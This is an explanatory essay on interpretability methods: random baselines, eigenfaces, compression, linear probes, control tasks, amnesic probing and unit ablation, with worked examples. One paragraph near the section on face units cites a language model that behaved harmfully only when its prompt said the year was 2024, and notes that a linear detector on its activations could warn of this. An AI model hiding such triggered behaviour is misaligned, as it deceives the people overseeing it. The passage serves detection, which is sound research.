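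Random baselines have become more common in 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends them for interpretability in general. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies one to a method that finds features in small groups of a language model's dimensions. Of 175 features, the method found none in random versions of two models and 11 in a random version of a third. The trained models scored clearly higher, though each was compared with only one random version.

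*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extends the comparison to 79 architectures. The trained models' activations predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex with an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.162 for untrained models. Squaring these correlations suggests that the untrained models explained roughly a fifth as much of the variation as the trained ones.

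Comparisons with untrained networks can also mislead. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) revisits an earlier finding that an untrained network predicted activity in human V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one. That result depended on image size and on how the analysis normalised the brain data. In a second dataset with its standard normalisation, the untrained network never predicted activity better than the trained one.

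### Why a cheap code has a unit for faces

A random baseline can show that training produced a face unit, but not that the network learned anything about faces beyond how to store them. The 2012 network was rewarded in training for reconstructing its input accurately with few active units. A small example shows how such training can produce a face unit.

Suppose a face consists of nine parts, each with its own unit, and the parts' directions are at right angles to one another. Rebuilding the face requires an activation of 1 from each unit. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, the penalty for the face is 9.

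Suppose a new unit's direction combines all nine parts. The sum of nine perpendicular directions of length 1 has a length of √9, or 3. If the new unit's direction must also have a length of 1, the unit can rebuild the whole face with an activation of 3. The reconstruction is equally accurate, but the penalty falls from 9 to 3. With a penalty weight of 0.1, as in the 2012 study, the unit lowers the weighted penalty by 0.6 on every picture with a face.

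Training adds up the loss over all pictures, so a unit's value depends on how often it reduces the loss. If 3% of pictures show a face, the face unit reduces the loss by an average of 0.018 per picture. A unit for an equally complex pattern that appears in one picture in a thousand reduces it by only 0.0006. A network with limited units therefore gains 30 times as much from the face unit. This calculation doesn't depend on the pattern being a face, so the network would learn a unit for a television channel's logo in the same way.

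Codes that minimise length also give frequent patterns shorter descriptions. An ideal code describes a pattern with probability $p$ in $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, or about 5 bits for something that appears in 3% of pictures. Describing nine parts separately at 5 bits each would take 45 bits.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how frequency affects which features a sparse autoencoder recovers, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, yet explained 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%, so recovery also depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity.

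Face units can appear consistently under such an objective. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports clusters of face-selective units in all four runs of an autoencoder, each started from different random weights, so the particular starting weights don't explain the clusters.

### Eigenfaces

Real faces vary, so a single unit can supply only what they have in common. Eigenfaces are a simple way to describe how they differ. They come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. When applied to aligned photographs of faces, it produces an average face and a set of eigenfaces, which look like ghostly faces. Adding different amounts of the eigenfaces to the average approximates each photograph.

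Here is an example with four faces of only four pixels each. The numbers give brightness from 0 to 100.

| | Left eye | Right eye | Cheek | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 55 | 55 | 85 | 65 |
| Face B | 45 | 45 | 95 | 75 |
| Face C | 35 | 35 | 65 | 45 |
| Face D | 25 | 25 | 75 | 55 |
| Average face, $m$ | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

The analysis finds two components:

$$u_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad u_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$$

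The first makes the whole face brighter, and accounts for 80% of the variation. The second makes the eyes brighter and the rest darker. For a new picture $x$, the coefficients and the reconstruction are

$$c_k=u_k\cdot(x-m),\qquad \hat{x}=m+c_1u_1+c_2u_2$$

A new face, (52, 50, 86, 68), differs from the average by (12, 10, 6, 8), so $c_1=18$ and $c_2=4$. Reconstructing the face from these two numbers instead of the original four gives (51, 51, 87, 67), which is within 1 of the original at every pixel. For a photograph with 10,000 pixels, a hundred or so coefficients can give a recognisable likeness.

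The same procedure can detect faces. For a plain grey wall, (60, 60, 60, 60), the coefficients are 10 and 30, and the reconstruction is (60, 60, 70, 50). The squared error is 200, compared with 4 for the new face. A rule that accepts any picture with an error below 50 would accept the face and reject the wall.

Yet few people would say that this procedure knows what a face is. It would also accept (70, 70, 50, 30), which it rebuilds perfectly even though the eyes are brighter than the cheek and mouth. Eigenfaces would know faces if that meant only having an efficient code for faces and a number that separates them from other pictures.

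Eigenfaces are closely related to autoencoders. An autoencoder with a narrow code and no non-linear functions minimises squared error when its code covers the same directions as the leading principal components. The 2012 network adds non-linear functions, several stages and a sparsity penalty, so it can form much more complex codes. A critic can still ask which of these additions makes the code knowledge of faces rather than a summary of them.

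### Whether compression excludes knowledge

In its best form, the argument from compression has five steps:

1. Training rewarded the network for rebuilding pictures cheaply, and for nothing else.
2. Under such a reward, a frequent pattern tends to get a unit of its own, whatever the pattern is.
3. Faces were frequent in the training pictures and resembled one another.
4. A face unit was therefore likely even if the network had learned nothing about faces except how to encode them.
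5. Encoding faces efficiently isn't enough for knowing what they are, as eigenfaces show.

The face unit alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. The network may still have knowledge, because this argument covers only one unit and the training objective that produced it. A training objective doesn't determine what a network learns in order to meet it.

The reply is that efficient compression itself requires knowledge, or something close to it. Any code implicitly assigns a probability $q(x)$ to each picture $x$, because it gives short descriptions to some pictures and long ones to others. If $p(x)$ is how often each picture really occurs, the average length in bits is

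$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ depends only on the pictures. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the code's probabilities are from the real ones, and it is zero only when they match. A code can therefore get shorter only by better fitting how pictures vary.

Suppose, for example, that each eye can look in eight directions. Recording the directions separately takes 3 bits per eye, or 6 bits in total. If the eyes point the same way 95% of the time, a code that takes this into account needs only about 3.4 bits on average. To save the other 2.6 bits, the code must include, in some form, the fact that the eyes usually point the same way.

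On this view, eigenfaces capture some structure. In the four-pixel example, both components change the two eyes equally, so the code includes the fact that the eyes are equally bright. Its mistake about bright eyes shows what it leaves out. Eigenfaces would then differ from a system that knows faces in how much structure they capture, not in whether they compress.

However, a code can be short without capturing structure. A numbered list of the 13,026 face photographs in the 2012 test set would identify each one in 14 bits, but the decoder would have to store every photograph, and the list could not encode a new face. The reply therefore applies only to codes that work on new pictures, or whose length includes the size of the decoder. Facts that a language model has memorised raise a similar problem.

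Defenders of the compression argument can accept all this and still deny that the network knows anything. The remaining disagreement is about whether capturing the structure of faces is enough for knowledge, or whether the network must also use that structure for something other than rebuilding pictures.

### Where the two views predict different results

Testing a network on new kinds of face can help show whether it has stored a common pattern or captured how faces vary. A stored pattern should work less well the more faces differ from the training photographs, even if people still recognise them easily. Eigenfaces fail in this way when a face shifts by a few pixels, because every component is tied to fixed positions. A network that has learned how lighting or viewpoint generally affects the appearance of objects should still work on a combination of face and lighting that it hasn't seen.

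Xu and colleagues' network distinguished faces from objects without having seen any faces in training, so success on new faces doesn't by itself show that a network has learned about faces. A better test would compare a network trained on ordinary faces with one trained on no faces, using masks, drawings and unusual lighting. Only the amount by which the first network did better could come from what it had learned about faces.

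To test whether a network's code has separate parts, researchers could train it on faces with glasses and faces with beards, but never on a face with both, and then have it reconstruct a face with both. If the network stores whole patterns, it should do poorly because it has no element for the new combination. If it has separate elements for glasses and beards, it should do nearly as well as on familiar faces.

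Eigenfaces would pass some tests of this kind, because their coefficients can be added together. They would fail when one thing hides another, since adding a hand to a mouth blends the two instead of covering the mouth. Ordinary reconstruction scores can't replace this test, because on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, autoencoders explained most of the variation while missing most of the features that produced it.

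A third difference is what depends on the unit. Under both views, switching off a face unit in an autoencoder should make its reconstructions of faces worse. The views differ on whether the unit also matters for other tasks, such as telling people apart or finding the body below a face. An eigenface coefficient is not used for such tasks until someone builds a system that does so.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied networks trained without labels, using an objective that compares pictures instead of rebuilding them. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words emerged, and disabling each group caused different problems with recognition. This is some evidence that the units do more than summarise common patterns, because recognition depended on them. But recognition could also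 depend on a stored pattern, so tests on new faces and new combinations would also be needed to show how much of the structure of faces the units capture.

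## Information that can be read out but is not used

Researchers call a property decodable if an outside observer can read it from a network's activations. For example, Zhao and colleagues could decode faces from object classifiers by retraining only the final layer. But the original networks had no face category, and the experiment doesn't show that they used the difference between faces and objects.

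### Mutual information

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let $T$ be a property of the input, such as whether a picture shows a face, and let $R$ be a unit's activation or a whole layer of them. Their mutual information is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),\qquad H(T)=-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

$H(T)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations. $H(T\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

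If half of all pictures show a face, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given picture shows one. Suppose a unit fires for 81.7% of the faces and stays silent for 81.7% of the other pictures, as the 2012 face unit may have done. Knowing whether the unit fired reduces the uncertainty to 0.69 bits, so the unit provides 0.31 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect detector.

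By this measure, though, the raw pixels do as well as a perfect detector, because the picture itself settles whether it shows a face. No later layer can do better. Every layer computes its activations from the layer before, and a calculation $f$ can lose information about $T$ but never add any:

$$I(T;R)\ \geq\ I(T;f(R))$$

This rule is called the data-processing inequality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the language model BERT. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle work out the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. If containing information about faces were enough to represent them, an image file would represent faces as well as any network does.

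A layer can put information into a more usable format. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore defines information relative to what a reader can compute. By that definition, a calculation such as decryption can create usable information.

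A network layer can do the same on a small scale. Suppose a picture has one pixel for each eye, either dark (0) or bright (1), and the task is to tell whether the eyes match. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two pixels can separate the matching pairs from the others. With any weights, the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the matching pairs can't both score higher than the other two.

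Suppose the next layer has two ReLU units, one for left minus right and one for right minus left. Their activations add up to 0 if the eyes match and 1 if they don't, so a threshold of ½ always gives the right answer. This layer loses information, because its output is the same for two dark eyes as for two bright eyes, but it makes whether the eyes match much easier to read out.

### Linear probes

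A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They keep the network's weights fixed, record its activations $h$ for labelled inputs, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$w\cdot h+b$$

positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. They then test the probe on new inputs. A probe of this form is linear, and the 2012 test, which put a threshold on one unit's activation, was in effect a linear probe with a single input.

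*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that the categories a network was trained on became steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next. The middle layers were not directly trained to do this. It was a side effect of training the network to separate the categories with a linear classifier at its last layer.

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. A large enough probe with enough examples could learn to detect faces from raw pixels, so its success on a later layer would reveal little about that layer. Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless recommend the most accurate probe available, because they want to estimate mutual information. If $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits, then

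$$I(T;R)\ \geq\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

and a better probe gives a closer estimate. A simple probe answers a different question, which is how easily something else, such as the next layer, could read the property.

A probe can extract less information than a network's activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. In six of 11 languages, their probes extracted slightly less information about parts of speech from BERT than from the word vectors. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, since its activations also identify the word. The probes didn't have enough data to extract all the information.

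A probe may also read something that merely accompanies the property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues point out in *Beyond Decodability* (2026) that many words almost always belong to one part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe can succeed by recognising the word. They also warn against comparing scores for different properties. In a speech model, their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean the speaker has more influence on the activations.

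As an alternative, Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of the probe. They predict the activations from a list of properties, then measure how much worse the prediction gets when one property is left out. They found that grammar and word identity each improve the prediction in a way the other properties don't. But they say this method is still only observational and can't show what the model does with either.

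### Controls with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to check how much a probe learns by itself. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog", for example, always had the same tag. A probe could get these right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

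| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points better on the random task. Its high score on parts of speech could therefore come largely from memorising words. Training on fewer examples widened the gap between the real and random tasks. Dropout, the most common way to regularise a probe, did not do so reliably.

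Comparing a probe's accuracy on real tags with its accuracy on random tags can change which layer looks best. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. But the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer's small advantage may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

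Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the same control on a random network, and accuracy fell substantially, so the control score also depends on the network's activations. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't lose credit for it. The control concerns only how a probe gets its score, so a property could pass it easily and still have no effect on the network's output.

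### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) looked for properties that can be read out of a network but that it doesn't use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied.

A probe could still tell past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that both networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%, still nearly equal.

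Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further and removed properties from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe for a property and subtracted the part of each activation that lay along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

They then trained new probes and repeated the subtraction until no probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done about 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

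| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as person or place) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

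Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT. Removing the information about parts of speech seriously damaged BERT's predictions, but removing the information about phrase boundaries did not harm them. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance for BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

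The result for phrase boundaries holds for one layer and one task. In that task, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains its high accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to help a little when BERT has to work out the word from context.

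Even if behaviour does not change after a property is removed, the network may still have been using it. The method removes only what linear probes can find, and Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that later layers had recovered the property. Barez and colleagues add that a network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way.

### A network that counts objects

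Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the information that can be decoded from a vision transformer with the information it uses. This kind of network cuts a picture into patches and keeps a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. In every layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens. An extra token, called CLS, collects information about the whole picture, and the network computes its answer from that token.

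The network, trained to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles, did so with 100% accuracy on new pictures. Linear probes at each layer tested whether the count could be read from a single token. Patching, which copies tokens from one picture's calculation into another's, tested whether the copied tokens changed the answer.

For example, one picture contained objects A and B, and another contained only A. In the middle layers, moving A's token from the two-object picture into the other one changed the answer from 1 to 2, and moving it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The token's source shouldn't have mattered if the token described only A. Probes on object tokens in these layers recovered the count poorly.

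In the final layers the pattern was reversed. Probes could read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer, seemingly because the CLS token had already received the information used to produce it. The object tokens still contain the count, but nothing later in the network uses it, much like the activation of the 2012 face unit in its network's highest layer.

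Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new signals into the token in the middle layers. If so, the network may overwrite the patched value, and the failure of patching in those layers wouldn't show that the original value was useless.

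The middle-layer object tokens carry some information about the count, because patching them can move the answer towards the other picture's count. But that information seems rough. When only one of four objects was left in a picture, patching in that object's token from the original picture raised the answer to 2, not 4. The probes may also have missed some of the information, because they were trained on about 750 pictures and each token has 768 numbers. The study covers one network and 20 pairs of pictures, so it doesn't show how common these mismatches are.

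### What a probe's weights leave out

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, its largest weights may not identify the parts responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. When they told the model to give wrong answers about whether statements were true, the probe still scored a true statement above a false one about 98% of the time.

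They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights and once by how much a small change in each feature affected the model's answer. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would produce fewer than one. The rank correlation was 0.10.

They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False":

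| What they removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by both probe weight and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features that best matched the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| The 16 features with the largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The share of switched answers rose to 27% with 54 features from the top of both rankings, compared with about 6% with 54 features that ranked highly only for the probe.

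The paper's title overstates these results, because removing the probe's whole direction clearly changed the model's answers. The attempt to find the important features from the probe's weights $w$ alone failed. If $f_i$ is a feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction, the feature adds $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ to the probe's output. A feature with $w\cdot d_i = 0.8$ and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.08, while one with $w\cdot d_i = 0.3$ and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. Taking activations into account when choosing the 16 features nearly tripled their effect.

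The difference between the groups was also smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues hadn't used for the rankings, where features near the top of both rankings switched 12.2% of answers and features that ranked highly only for the probe switched 8.5%. The switches didn't make the model more honest either, since 86 of 90 in one test went from "True" to "False". These results come from one layer of one model on one task.

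The share of an activation that lies along a direction also doesn't reliably show whether the network uses that direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed a direction that separates text from pictures in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. That direction accounted for only about 0.14% of the variation in activations in the layer where removing it had the largest effect. Yet accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on written navigation problems and rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. In another model, BAGEL, a probe along a single direction was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did no special harm to spatial reasoning.

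### Four combinations, and where the face unit belongs

A property can be easy or hard to decode, and the network's output may or may not depend on it. The count in Huang and Chang's network provides an example of all four combinations:

| | Patching changes the answer | Patching doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to decode** | CLS token in the final layers | Object tokens in the final layers |
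| **Hard to decode** | Object tokens in the middle layers | CLS token in the early layers |

Probes can decode both parts of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT. The model uses parts of speech, but it doesn't use phrase boundaries, at least when the word is visible. If a network uses information that is "hard to decode", that information must be present in some form, so the label only means that it is hard for a particular probe to decode.

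The 2012 face unit belongs in the top right of the table. Its activation separated faces from other pictures fairly well, but in the network trained on YouTube frames, no later layer received its output. If the same unit were in the middle of a larger network, later layers might or might not use it, and its activations would look the same either way. A unit that separates faces badly could matter more to the output than one that separates them well, since a later layer can combine it with other units.

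Information that a network doesn't use can still be useful to people. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that behaved normally when the year in its prompt was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. A simple linear detector on the model's activations distinguished the two cases almost perfectly. That is enough for a warning system, even if the detector relies on information that plays no part in producing the harmful behaviour.

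### Whether networks keep information they never use

One could argue that a clear face signal in a trained network is itself evidence that the network uses it. On this argument, training changes the weights to reduce the loss, and a network has a limited number of units, so information that takes up space without helping should eventually disappear.

Training removes useless information only if keeping it makes the loss worse. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training a network to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* in the network's activations well above chance.

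They repeated the experiment with networks of 10 to 600 units. The smaller networks kept less information about the *c* but solved the task about as well as the larger ones. The objection is therefore partly right, since networks do tend to lose useless information when they have few units. Larger networks are under less pressure to remove it.

Unused information can also be preserved along with useful information. A network that uses only the meaning of the verb "walk" may keep the form "walked", which also preserves the tense. Barez and colleagues mention that unused information can also be left over from earlier processing. An early layer may use a property for one step, after which the property remains in the activations but no later layer uses it.

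The objection is stronger for the 2012 network, because its training penalised activity. If the face unit had often been active without any benefit, training would have tended to make it less active. The filter units that drive it therefore probably helped reconstruct frames that contained faces. But that benefit came from reproducing the frames more accurately, which didn't require any other part of the network to treat the face unit's activation as a sign of a face.

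## Switching a unit off

Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit by replacing the unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input, then measuring how the output changes. This is called ablation, or lesioning, by analogy with brain damage. The weights stay the same and the other units compute as before, but later layers receive the substitute value.

### Choosing the substitute value

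Suppose a unit's activation is 8 for pictures of faces and 4 for all other pictures, and half of the pictures show faces. A later unit subtracts 6 from that activation to get a face score, and the network answers "face" if the score is positive. In the intact network, the score is +2 for faces and −2 for everything else.

| Substitute | Face score after ablation | What the ablation tests |
|---|---|---|
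| Zero | −6 for every picture | What the network does when the unit is silent |
| Average activation, 6 | 0 for every picture | What depends on the unit's variation between pictures |
| Resampled: activation on a randomly chosen picture | +2 or −2, whatever the picture shows | What happens when the unit has a normal value unrelated to the picture |

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value for the model. The unit in the example never has an activation of zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that gives the network its lowest loss.

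Averages and resampled values usually keep activations closer to normal. But as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If someone averaged the unit's activation over faces alone, the substitute would be 8, and the network would classify every picture as a face. Similarly, in a language model, if one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its last position is its own activation, so the ablation removes nothing there.

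In networks that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less harm than setting them to their averages. A likely reason is that many units are usually at zero anyway. AlexNet's butterfly unit, for example, is at zero for more than four fifths of photographs.

### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for its preferred category, then set the unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test pictures rose. They ranked the units by selectivity and by rise in loss, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

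In small networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than other units.

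These results concern the average over all categories, which can barely change even when accuracy falls sharply in a few. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common categories lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

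Removing another unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 percentage points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

Among 365 categories, some will show large losses by luck. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on 5% of pictures, at random and equally often for better and for worse. With 200 test pictures per category, the worst-hit category would still typically lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random combinations of units. This did less damage to individual categories, so luck is unlikely to explain the largest losses.

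Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that selectivity is still only weakly related to this kind of damage, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a category, but many were unimportant. Selectivity is more useful for predicting which category will suffer. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from a unit's selectivity for each category. On units from networks it hadn't seen, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 categories.

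The first design tests whether selective units matter more than other units to the whole task, and the second tests whether a unit matters to particular categories. Neither can show whether networks need selective units at all, because both remove units from a network whose other weights were trained alongside them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective:

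$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained a network called ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with different values of $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with $\alpha=0$ |
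| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | Higher | About 25% |

Reducing selectivity below the level the network would normally learn improved accuracy slightly, while increasing it far above that level halved accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, combinations of units could still separate the categories about as well as before.

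The experiment shows that image classifiers can work well without very selective units. It doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't use the selective units it has, since a network can depend on the solution it learned even if training could have produced another. The poor results with high selectivity are also ambiguous, because a strong extra training objective may interfere with learning in other ways.

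### Removing face units from networks and brains

The strongest evidence for specialised face processing in a network comes from lesions that affect face and object recognition differently. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise both faces and objects. Lesioning the parts most important for one task mainly damaged performance on that task.

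Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If faces were simply harder to recognise, both lesions should have damaged face recognition more. But Dobs and colleagues chose the parts by their importance to each task rather than by what activated them. Their result shows that the two tasks depend on different parts of the network. It doesn't show that a search for face-selective activations would have found those parts.

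In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang (2022) chose units by their activations in a network trained to recognise people. Using 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, Wang identified units that responded strongly to one person and units that responded strongly to several. These units are selective for identity, but they don't necessarily respond more to faces than to objects.

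Setting all the single-person units to zero reduced recognition about as much as removing a random 10% of the network's units. Removing all the units that responded to several people reduced recognition less. Removing both groups had about the same effect as removing a random 30% of units. Wang concludes that the two groups can compensate for each other.

Whether these units are special depends on how many there were. If the single-person units made up 10% of the network, removing them did no more harm than removing the same number of random units. Wang also measured recognition with a separate classifier trained on each layer's activations, so the experiment shows how much information about identity could still be decoded after the units were removed. The accuracy of the network's own answers could have fallen more.

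*Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons* (Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo, 2015) tested whether face cells help monkeys tell male faces from female ones. The researchers used a virus to make neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques produce a protein that suppresses firing under laser light. The light affected an area about a millimetre across, and at a typical site it removed about a third of the spikes that a picture evoked.

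When they lit areas rich in face cells, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the animal's visual field. This fits the anatomy, since these cells respond mainly to that side. Accuracy didn't change significantly for faces on the same side. Lighting areas with few face cells had no detectable effect, although it suppressed firing by a similar amount. Lighting a face area before the virus injection also had no detectable effect, so heat from the laser doesn't explain the result. A drug that silenced a wider area, about three millimetres across, produced a 5.5-point difference in accuracy between the two sides.

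The experiment shows that activity in these areas helps monkeys distinguish faces, but not how. Afraz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell male from female faces using each area's activity. Silencing an area impaired the monkeys more where this classifier was more accurate (a correlation of 0.60 in size) and where cells were more face-selective (0.57). The same areas tended to score highly on both measures, so the cells might detect a face and allow later areas to analyse it, or they might supply the information about sex directly. The team didn't test the monkeys on other objects, so the impairment may not be specific to faces.

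### Two face units that cover for each other

If switching a unit off has only a small effect, the result is hard to interpret because another part of the network may serve the same function. Suppose units A and B each have an activation of 1 for a face and 0 for anything else. A later unit adds the two activations and answers "face" if the sum is above ½. Switching off A alone leaves the sum at 1 for a face, so the answer doesn't change.

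| | A | B | Sum for a face | Faces recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Removing either unit changes nothing, while removing both destroys face recognition. If $\delta$ is the loss of accuracy after an ablation, the damage that single ablations miss is

$$\delta_{AB}-\delta_A-\delta_B=100-0-0=100\text{ percentage points}$$

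A third unit, C, could have the same activations as A and B but an output weight of zero. Removing C would also change nothing. Recording activations and removing units one at a time therefore can't distinguish C, which has no effect on the answer, from A, which can support face recognition by itself.

Removing units in pairs would reveal the difference, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and backups may involve larger groups. Zhou and colleagues instead removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy in a given category. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy in that category by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

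Some training methods encourage redundancy, including dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can compensate by copying the same information into several units. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout in the last convolutional layer, removing any single unit there reduced accuracy on individual categories much less than it did without dropout.

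### Compensation by later layers

In language models, later layers can compensate for an ablation and preserve the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that this often happened when researchers removed one attention layer, even in models trained without dropout.

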